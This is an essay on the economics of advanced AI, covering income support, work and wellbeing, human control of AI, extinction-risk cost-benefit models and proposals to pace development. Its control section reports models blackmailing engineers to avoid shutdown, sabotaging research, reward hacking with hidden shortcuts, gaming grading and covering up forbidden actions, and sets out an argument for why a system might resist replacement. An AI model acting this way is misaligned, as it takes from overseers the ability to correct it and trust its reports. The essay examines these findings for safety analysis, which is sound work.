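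Proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ in who controls the capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main ones. With a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, people influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and receives dividends even if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, people own the shares and cast the shareholder votes themselves.

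The fund has the worst timing problem. If it buys at market prices after investors have recognised AI's value, it earns only ordinary returns, and buying a quarter of the country's capital would be enormously expensive. It would also let politicians interfere in a large part of the economy. Individual shares avoid some of that interference, but people in financial difficulty may sell them cheaply. Banning sales would prevent this but would also make the shares useless in an emergency.

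Cash payments can start sooner and let people decide what they need, including whether to buy shares, but a later government can cut them. A universal payment is expensive because much of it goes to people who don't need it, although higher taxes can recover that part. A negative income tax reduces the payment as earnings rise. For example, someone with no earnings might get $20,000 and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, so the payment would end once earnings reached $40,000. That saves money but weakens the incentive to take a low-paid job.

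*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 measures and recommends a negative income tax as the basis of a "least regret" strategy. It assessed them through an automated evaluation with multiple agents, which is much weaker evidence than a trial with real households.

AI companies have made their own proposals. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested funding a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announces $350 million in further investments, including $200 million for policy research. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* objects that redistribution volunteered by AI companies can't work, because the people affected usually have to force the powerful to accept a new social contract. This objection is a reason to put any such promise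 into law, but it doesn't make the taxes a bad idea.

### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays people who have to accept a lower-paid job. Under a US programme for workers displaced by trade, those aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The programme has not accepted workers who lost their jobs after June 2022. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that eligibility raised employment and earnings in the short run. But wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find work, and it would be hard to establish which job losses AI had caused.

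Retraining has a mixed record. The best results come from programmes that select applicants carefully and prepare them for occupations where local employers are hiring. General programmes often do much less. Training for workers displaced by trade raised their earnings over the following decade, but the effect faded towards the end, possibly because technology kept changing what employers wanted. AI could make that problem worse by becoming able to do the new job before the worker has time to benefit.

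Both measures make most sense if AI displaces people gradually and leaves other jobs for them. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a DeepMind Institute essay with the same title as the paper on 24 measures, evaluates eleven policies by how they affect people's agency and welfare, how durable they are across scenarios, and how feasible they are. By these standards, wage insurance is feasible but not durable, since it fails if jobs disappear. A large public fund could pay out whether or not there are jobs, but is much harder to set up. It therefore seems sensible to start by helping displaced workers while building the ability to tax or own capital, instead of waiting to see which scenario occurs.

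### What income cannot replace

Workers can bargain because employers lose money when they stop working. People who live on transfers have no equivalent threat. Trammell and Ho illustrate the problem with an extreme proposal to give each citizen a switch that could shut down some valuable equipment, much as a strike does. They also point out that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. That is encouraging, but the support may not extend to people who have never worked. According to Dynan and colleagues, Americans protect Social Security partly because they believe retirees earned it by working.

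Losing a job also harms people in ways beyond the lost income. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and others. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, the death rate among people who lost their jobs was 79 percent higher in the first year and still 11 percent higher twenty years later. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, although their day-to-day mood is often about the same.

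In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted wellbeing best. Status, a structured day and a sense of shared purpose also mattered, but social contact had no clear effect of its own.

Many people want to work even when they can afford to stop. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working. The average Swedish prize, a little under $400,000, would not pay for a long retirement, but one of the American studies had an average prize of $7.2 million. Dynan and colleagues describe an experiment in a refugee camp in which employment improved wellbeing more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to work temporarily without pay.

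Retirees show that people can live well without a job. Chan and colleagues report that over 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, wellbeing changed little for about 70 percent, and another 25 percent recovered after an initial decline. But the 20 to 30 percent who feel forced to retire do worse, and early retirement appears to speed up cognitive decline. An hour or two of volunteering a week seems to help older people, though healthier people may also be more likely to volunteer.

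Governments could provide jobs instead of cash. In a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future where machines do almost all paid work, 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent preferred a universal payment. Gulf state citizens who hold government jobs report high wellbeing, but these jobs have offered unusually good pay and light work. Young people there often stay unemployed while they wait for a government job, and whole populations can come to depend on the state.

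The stigma of not working might fade if hardly anybody had a job. Long-term unemployed Germans become much more satisfied when they reach retirement, probably because other people no longer expect them to work. But automation is unlikely to reach everyone at once, so the first people to lose their jobs would still live among people who had kept theirs.

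## Whether people would stay in control of more capable systems

Most growth models treat AI as equipment that does what its owner wants. In Y = AK + BL, for example, machines produce output for people to consume or invest, and the equation has no term for machines that produce something else. If this assumption is wrong, rapid growth can leave people with less than they had before. Output that grows by 20 percent a year for ten years reaches 6.2 times its starting level, but if AI systems by then direct 90 percent of it to purposes that nobody chose, people have 0.62 times what they started with.

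Erdil and Besiroglu consider that AI might be too hard to align for wide use, but only as a possible obstacle to explosive growth. People might still use poorly aligned AI widely, because it seems trustworthy or because their rivals use it, and the economy could then grow fast while people lost control of the AI.

The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Training shapes an AI system's goals only imperfectly.
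2. People struggle to check work that they could not do themselves.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals may resist correction.
4. Competition rewards firms and governments that delegate more to AI.

Imperfect goals and weak checking are enough to cause expensive mistakes. Competition would spread these mistakes through the economy, and they would be hard to undo if AI systems resisted correction.

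### How well training shapes goals

Developers cannot write a goal into a model directly, so they reward behaviour that looks right. But several different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write correct code, or it may learn only to pass tests. Developers can't tell which it has learned until it faces a case the tests don't cover.

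Today's models, however, mostly behave well. Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) calls most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but remains very worried about future models.

Anthropic has studied the harmful actions that models from several companies sometimes took in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The model could not have learned about the dilemmas in its original training, which came before Anthropic published them.

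| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training only on examples of good behaviour barely helped, even though the examples closely resembled the test. The advice was much less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma rather than the AI, yet training on it worked as well as training on a set of examples 28 times larger. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. The quality of the advice also mattered, since the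 rate of harmful actions rose from 1 to 19 percent when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

This is good evidence that developers can improve a model's behaviour beyond the cases they train on. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, since a model could do well on these tests for several reasons. A rate of 1 percent can also matter at scale. If agents did a billion tasks a day and one in 10,000 offered a similar temptation, that rate would mean about 1,000 harmful actions a day.

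*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also describe training that failed to carry over. After training on scenarios like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than later models. Lindsey wrote seven months after their paper, so the better methods evidently have not solved the problem.

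### Checking work that people could not do

Patients usually can't judge a surgeon's technique, so they rely on exams, second opinions and lawsuits, which all depend on other people with a surgeon's knowledge. If an AI system were better than every expert, nobody would have comparable knowledge to judge its work.

Models' written reasoning helps people stay in control because it lets them read how a model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally made this reasoning less informative in a small training run. A penalty for earning the reward without properly doing the task also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

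Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the change. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

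This was one small run, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But written reasoning may become less useful even if developers avoid this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

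The best reason to think people may still be able to check AI's work is that checking is often much easier than doing. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. AI can also help with the checking, and it already does some kinds of safety research very well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, an agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, checked its score on safety tests and tried again. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

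Those agents had a score to improve, but no such score exists for some of the hardest safety problems, such as supervising an AI that is better at the work than its supervisors. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems, because people may misjudge the results and miss the AI's mistakes.

AI can help most with failures that people already know how to measure. People still have to decide which failures to look for and whether a proposed safety method makes sense. If companies automate AI research, this human work could fall behind.

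### Resisting correction

An AI system could resist being switched off or replaced without fearing death, because either would stop it from pursuing its goal. Suppose a system will achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running, but none if its developers replace it. If replacement is 20 percent likely, preventing it would gain the system 20 units on average, whatever the goal is. A system that pursued its goal consistently would therefore have a reason to prevent replacement, unless accepting correction was part of the goal.

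Many critics reply that this describes an idealised machine. Today's models don't obviously pursue one goal across everything they do, and developers train them to accept correction. Developers might also build systems that stop at a good enough result instead of seeking the best possible one, an approach known as satisficing, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends. A system that needed only 70 units and already had them would gain nothing by preventing its replacement.

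The evidence is mixed. Sonnet 4 used blackmail in fictional dilemmas, which shows that a model can act against people who want to shut it down. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Lindsey writes that, outside such tests, Claude and other AIs have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

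When an AI system covers up a problem, correction becomes harder because developers can't fix what they don't know about. Hiding a problem is still far short of being able to keep running when people are determined to stop the system. Whether a system could do that would depend heavily on how much access and independence people had already given it.

### Why competition rewards delegation

O'Neill and colleagues argue that competition, profit and speed push AI companies away from safety, and they would rather see tools that help people than agents that act alone. But a firm that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. If approval takes an hour and the AI takes a second, the cautious firm is slower even when the person approves everything.

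Competition also rewards safety to some extent. A bank will not keep paying for an agent that loses its money, so AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their systems reliable. Most firms have also been slow to give AI much work. These pressures depend on the buyer noticing failures and bearing the losses, so they work badly when the harm appears years later or falls on somebody else.

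### The cost of verification

Catalini and colleagues argue that verification, or checking AI's work, will limit the economy more than a shortage of intelligence will. The cost of producing work falls as computing gets cheaper and AI learns more, but the cost of checking it depends on people's time. Suppose AI can write an engineering report for $100, and an engineer charges $50 to check it. If the writing cost falls tenfold each year and the engineer's fee stays the same, then after two years the report costs $1 to write and $50 to check.

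| Year | Writing | Checking | Total | Checking as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $50 | $150 | 33% |
| 1 | $10 | $50 | $60 | 83% |
| 2 | $1 | $50 | $51 | 98% |
| 3 | $0.10 | $50 | $50.10 | 99.8% |

After the first year, cheaper writing hardly lowers the total cost. The number of engineers also limits output. If 100 engineers can each check eight reports a day, the firm can use only 800 checked reports a day, even if AI could write a million.

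Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why the first AI products to spread were those whose output a person can check in seconds, such as a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code. They worry most about long, important projects that AI can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check.

Firms may then decide not to check. Suppose one unchecked report in 100 contains an error that does $20,000 of damage. The average damage is $200 a report, so spending $50 on a check is worthwhile for society. But if the firm that uses the report bears only a tenth of the damage, its average loss is $20, so it saves money by skipping the check. Output and hidden errors both rise. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", where measured output is very high but much of it does not give people what they wanted.

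They recommend making firms liable for the damage. If the firm in the example had to pay the full $200, it would check every report. Liability works less well for very large harms, because a firm worth $10 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage. Governments could require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand checks.

Using AI as the checker is cheaper but may give false confidence. If two AI systems each miss 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1 percent. If they learned from similar data and miss the same errors, together they still miss 10 percent.

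The supply of human checkers may also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and firms are already hiring fewer young people in some of the occupations most exposed to AI. Suppose it takes ten years to become an expert, experts then work for thirty years, and firms start hiring 20 percent fewer beginners. The number of experts would stay the same for ten years, then fall slowly until it was 20 percent lower after forty years, so firms would notice the shortage long after they cut hiring.

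Catalini and colleagues probably overstate how closely the cost of checking is tied to human time, because people don't have to check everything. If an engineer inspects 300 randomly chosen reports and finds no serious errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the reports contain one. A sample of 300 is enough whether there are a thousand reports or a billion. Software tests and computer-checked proofs can reduce the human work further.

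Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. To establish with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in a million tasks, people would have to inspect about 3 million tasks without finding a failure. Sampling also assumes that the inspected work is typical, which would be false if a system behaved better when it recognised a test. Firms can probably afford to verify ordinary work, but the need for verification seriously limits the use of AI systems in jobs where a single failure would be intolerable.

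### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, firms and governments have less reason to respond to what people want.

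This could happen through taxes. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 of revenue from people's work. A strike by a tenth of workers costs it $8, which is a good reason to listen to them. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and work provides only $10, the same strike costs $1. The government can then ignore its citizens with little loss of revenue, even if it has not become hostile to them, and it has more to lose by upsetting the AI companies.

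Each step toward relying on AI can look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm replaces staff because AI is cheaper, and a ministry uses AI because it answers letters faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect the resulting losses of human control to reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for looser rules, which let them automate more. By the time people notice the problem, they may have too little economic or political power to reverse it.

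One reply is that people don't need a job to have legal rights, own property or vote. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a worker's, and shareholders can replace a company's managers without working there. Pensioners do very well in many democracies, although few of them could threaten to strike.

The history of oil gives this reply some support. Oil revenue also lets a government depend less on taxing its citizens. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered large oil fields, and it has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies, which developed on oil revenue without strong elected parliaments, pay generous benefits but give citizens little say over who rules. So established institutions can survive a fall in the government's need for tax. But a fully automated economy would not need people as workers, officials and police, as Norway still did, and it would have no workers with a reason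 to protect pensioners because they expect to retire one day themselves.

Legal rights also need somebody to enforce them. If AI systems did most of the work of courts, police forces and tax offices, a judgment against a powerful company would have an effect only if those systems carried it out. Shareholders and voters would also struggle to control decisions they could not understand, and people who own little capital would have few shareholder votes anyway. Law, ownership and votes would probably slow people's loss of influence a great deal. Over the long run, they would protect people only if AI systems reliably obeyed the law and people could check that they did.

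### The dispute over delegating decisions

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about which decisions people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

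Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people will want AI to make decisions when lives or safety are at stake, though society will need time to adapt. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they will make worse decisions than AI would.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic, but the company replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

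Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

Some people in the industry expect humans to hand control to AI, though they don't want this to happen. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls this the "silent consensus" and says people agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but saw no other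 option after superintelligence. He thought AI rule would be much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

The executives disagree less than their statements suggest, since all of them sell systems that make decisions and none publicly wants AI to govern. The difficult cases fall between driving a car and running a country. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a case much closer to governing than driving is, a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps guided by human values.

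In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that AI companies know handing control to AI is unpopular but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers at least as good is not building superintelligence. That may be right if a handover would be a single, permanent event. But people can also delegate one decision at a time, and then it matters a great deal whether they can take back control of each one.

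A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and a city can ban the cars if they turn out to be dangerous. But a ban becomes more disruptive as people forget how to drive. Similarly, a hospital that lets AI choose treatments can return to human judgement next month if it still employs experienced doctors. Twenty years later, it may still have the legal right to switch back but have no doctors who have ever chosen a treatment themselves.

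## How much risk of catastrophe growth can justify

If people lost control of AI, or if someone misused it, the result could be human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which came out in a journal the following year, Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. His rule is to use AI only if

(1 − chance of extinction) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI,

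where death counts as zero welfare.

The rule requires a dollar value for a year of life. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety regulations. A 40-year-old may have 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption per person.

### A simplified one-off choice

As a simpler illustration than Jones's own models, suppose that AI either kills everyone at once or raises consumption permanently, and that without AI, consumption would stay at today's level. Life today is worth 6 points. γ (risk aversion) again determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. If c is consumption relative to today, welfare is 6 + ln(c) when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/(welfare with AI).

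| Consumption with AI | Welfare if γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk | Welfare if γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| Ten times | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| Infinite | Infinite | Anything below 100% | 7 | 14% |

With γ at 2, the first doubling of consumption adds half a point, the next a quarter, and so on. Even infinite consumption would add only one point to the six that people already have, so it can't justify more than a 14 percent risk.

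An upper limit on welfare also limits the acceptable risk, but doesn't reduce it to zero. Even with γ at 2, a 5 percent chance of extinction would be well worth taking for a tenfold gain.

### What Jones finds

In Jones's main model, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, so people who turn AI down still become rich eventually. With γ at 2, this growth halves the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption, from 14 to 7 percent. He also considers AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-time risk worth taking.

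| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years of life don't lose value the way a second television does. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. Better medicine therefore justifies nearly all of the acceptable risk. If narrower and safer AI systems could find most of the same treatments, the case for taking a large risk with superintelligence would be much weaker.

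Small changes in the risk can also reverse the decision. In a simpler model, Jones lets people choose how long to use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year. With logarithmic utility and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, they should use it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start. Life in this model is worth six years' consumption, so a 2 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 12 percent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain.

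### Testing the assumptions

Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With γ at 2, a risk that large is too high if AI brings only 10 percent growth, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. The disagreement about whether to proceed is therefore partly about how much AI would improve medicine.

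The weight given to future generations matters even more. In one of Jones's examples, giving the distant future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and towards zero in the limit, because extinction would be a greater loss and ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. That figure is a poor guide to policy because it assumes that birth rates stay the same, so the population grows faster forever, and that medicine would never make the same progress without AI. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting of the future, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

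He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people consider extinction much worse, which would lower all of these limits.

Everyone would bear the risk, but some people might not share in the gains. In the one-off example with γ at 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept a 26 percent risk for a tenfold gain, and someone with twice the average should accept only 6 percent. But poorer people are less likely to own the machines, so they might gain less. A household whose consumption rose by only 10 percent should accept a risk of no more than about 1.5 percent.

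Extinction is also the only catastrophe in Jones's calculation. If people survived and grew rich but lost control of their governments, that would count as a success. Ruan (2026) similarly objects in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that consumption and survival leave out much of a good life, including agency and relationships.

Delay also does harm, since people would die while waiting for treatments AI could have found. With Jones's assumptions and γ at 2, waiting ten years is as bad as a 1.6 percent chance of extinction if AI only raises growth, and a 5.8 percent chance if it also halves the death rate. If AI does both and the risk today is 5 percent, a ten-year wait is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. If the risk is 10 percent, the wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 5 percent.

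In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff (2026) argues that governments can correct rules that turn out too strict, but may not be able to undo the results of rushing. That is a good reason to prefer caution when the two mistakes are otherwise similarly bad, though it doesn't help people who die during the delay.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

People can also try to make AI safer. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

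In his baseline, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1 percent, and spending could remove half of it. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if it ignores future generations. The average across 10 million simulations with different inputs is 8.1 percent. In a third of them, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

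These percentages look much too high given Jones's assumptions. He estimates that removing the whole avoidable half of the risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost 158 percent of a year's GDP and remove only part of that risk. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years of safety work with only one year of lost consumption.

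A more modest claim, that the world should spend far more on AI safety, is easier to defend. In a 2025 talk, Jones guessed that the world spends about $1 billion a year on it and said that $100 billion would be easy to justify. Over ten years, $100 billion a year would cost about $3,000 per American. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. The extra spending may well achieve that because so little is spent now, but nobody has measured its effect.

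Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even without giving future generations special weight. They consider this a better basis for democratic policy than arguments about the far future, which would imply that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices.

### Adopting slowly while the harms are uncertain

Jones treats the risk as something people face once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) instead models people who learn about the danger over time and adopt AI one industry at a time. In its example, people initially think there is a 20 percent chance that AI will lead to a disaster. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without a disaster slightly lowers their estimate. It falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after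 40.

If the disaster happens, half of the industries that use AI can't switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times what AI produces there. The best approach is therefore to adopt AI first where the possible damage is smallest and expand as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

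Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster progress also makes future output so valuable that the loss from a short delay is relatively small. If the possible damage is small compared with what AI produces, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

The figure of 40 to 60 years depends heavily on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn equally fast however widely they use AI. That may be reasonable for some kinds of misuse, but other problems appear only when hospitals or banks start using a system. In those cases, trying AI in a few places would teach people more than waiting.

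### Why developers may take too much risk

Suppose five companies are building AI, and each adds 2 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. If each life is valued at $10 million, the risk one company adds costs its 1,000 owners and employees $200 million in total. If the company expects to earn $100 billion, they gain by continuing. But the same added risk costs 340 million Americans $68 trillion, and people in other countries bear it too. The company has little reason to count those costs to others, even though its own staff would die too.

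A company that stopped alone would also leave the other four companies' 8 points in place. Jones compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that all slow down but gains little by slowing down alone. A company's leaders may also believe that they are more careful than their rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

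Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each industry's use of AI based on the expected harm that firms ignore. If governments can't set a separate tax for every industry, they could keep AI out of the most dangerous ones until the risk looks low enough. Jones suggests a very large tax on AI chips, perhaps ten times their price, with the revenue going to safety research. He thinks China might agree to a similar tax because it doesn't want a catastrophe either, and outside inspectors could verify that both countries charge it. Such an agreement would be easier to check than a promise to develop AI carefully. But a tax that high would delay useful medicine.

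### Why harm could come before growth

Weak links slow the gains from AI, but Jones argues that they could speed up the harm. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed, although most of the shuttle worked. Similarly, someone could do enormous damage by using AI to break into a single target, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the formula for weak links, losing a task can lower output much more than improving it can raise output. Suppose payment systems account for 2 percent of spending, and σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, is 0.5. Making payments infinitely good would raise output by only 2 percent. Losing 90 percent of them would lower output by 15 percent, and losing all of them would stop production. A short failure in a real economy would do less damage than this, because people can use cash and engineers can restore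 systems.

Defenders can use AI too, but they have to protect every essential system, while an attacker may need to break only one. Jones worries that AI could be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because billions of people might have access to it (Gilson 2026). Catastrophic misuse could therefore become possible while growth is still close to 2 percent, and governments that wait for a jump in GDP could act too late.

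### Proposals to slow the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Developing these tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should now build up their ability to act, because they could regulate badly if they move too early or lose their chance if they move too late.

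Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

By the earlier calculation, a wait of that length would be as bad as a 0.1 to 0.2 percent chance of extinction if it delayed every benefit of AI, including a halved death rate. The harm is probably smaller, because companies could still use the new model for other work. But waiting alone would achieve almost nothing. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the estimated chance of disaster falls only from 20 to 19.8 percent after 90 days without one. The value of Amodei's proposal depends on whether evaluators can find serious problems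 in that time and whether anyone acts on them.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping regulation to benefit themselves. The concern is reasonable. If complying with the rules costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $50 billion, but half the budget of a start-up with $100 million.

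A rule can reduce risk even if it benefits the company that proposed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the industry's resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. A less competitive industry could therefore sometimes be safer, but it could also charge customers more and have more political influence. Applying the rules only to developers of the most powerful models would exempt most start-ups, and publicly funding the evaluators would make them less dependent on the companies they inspect.
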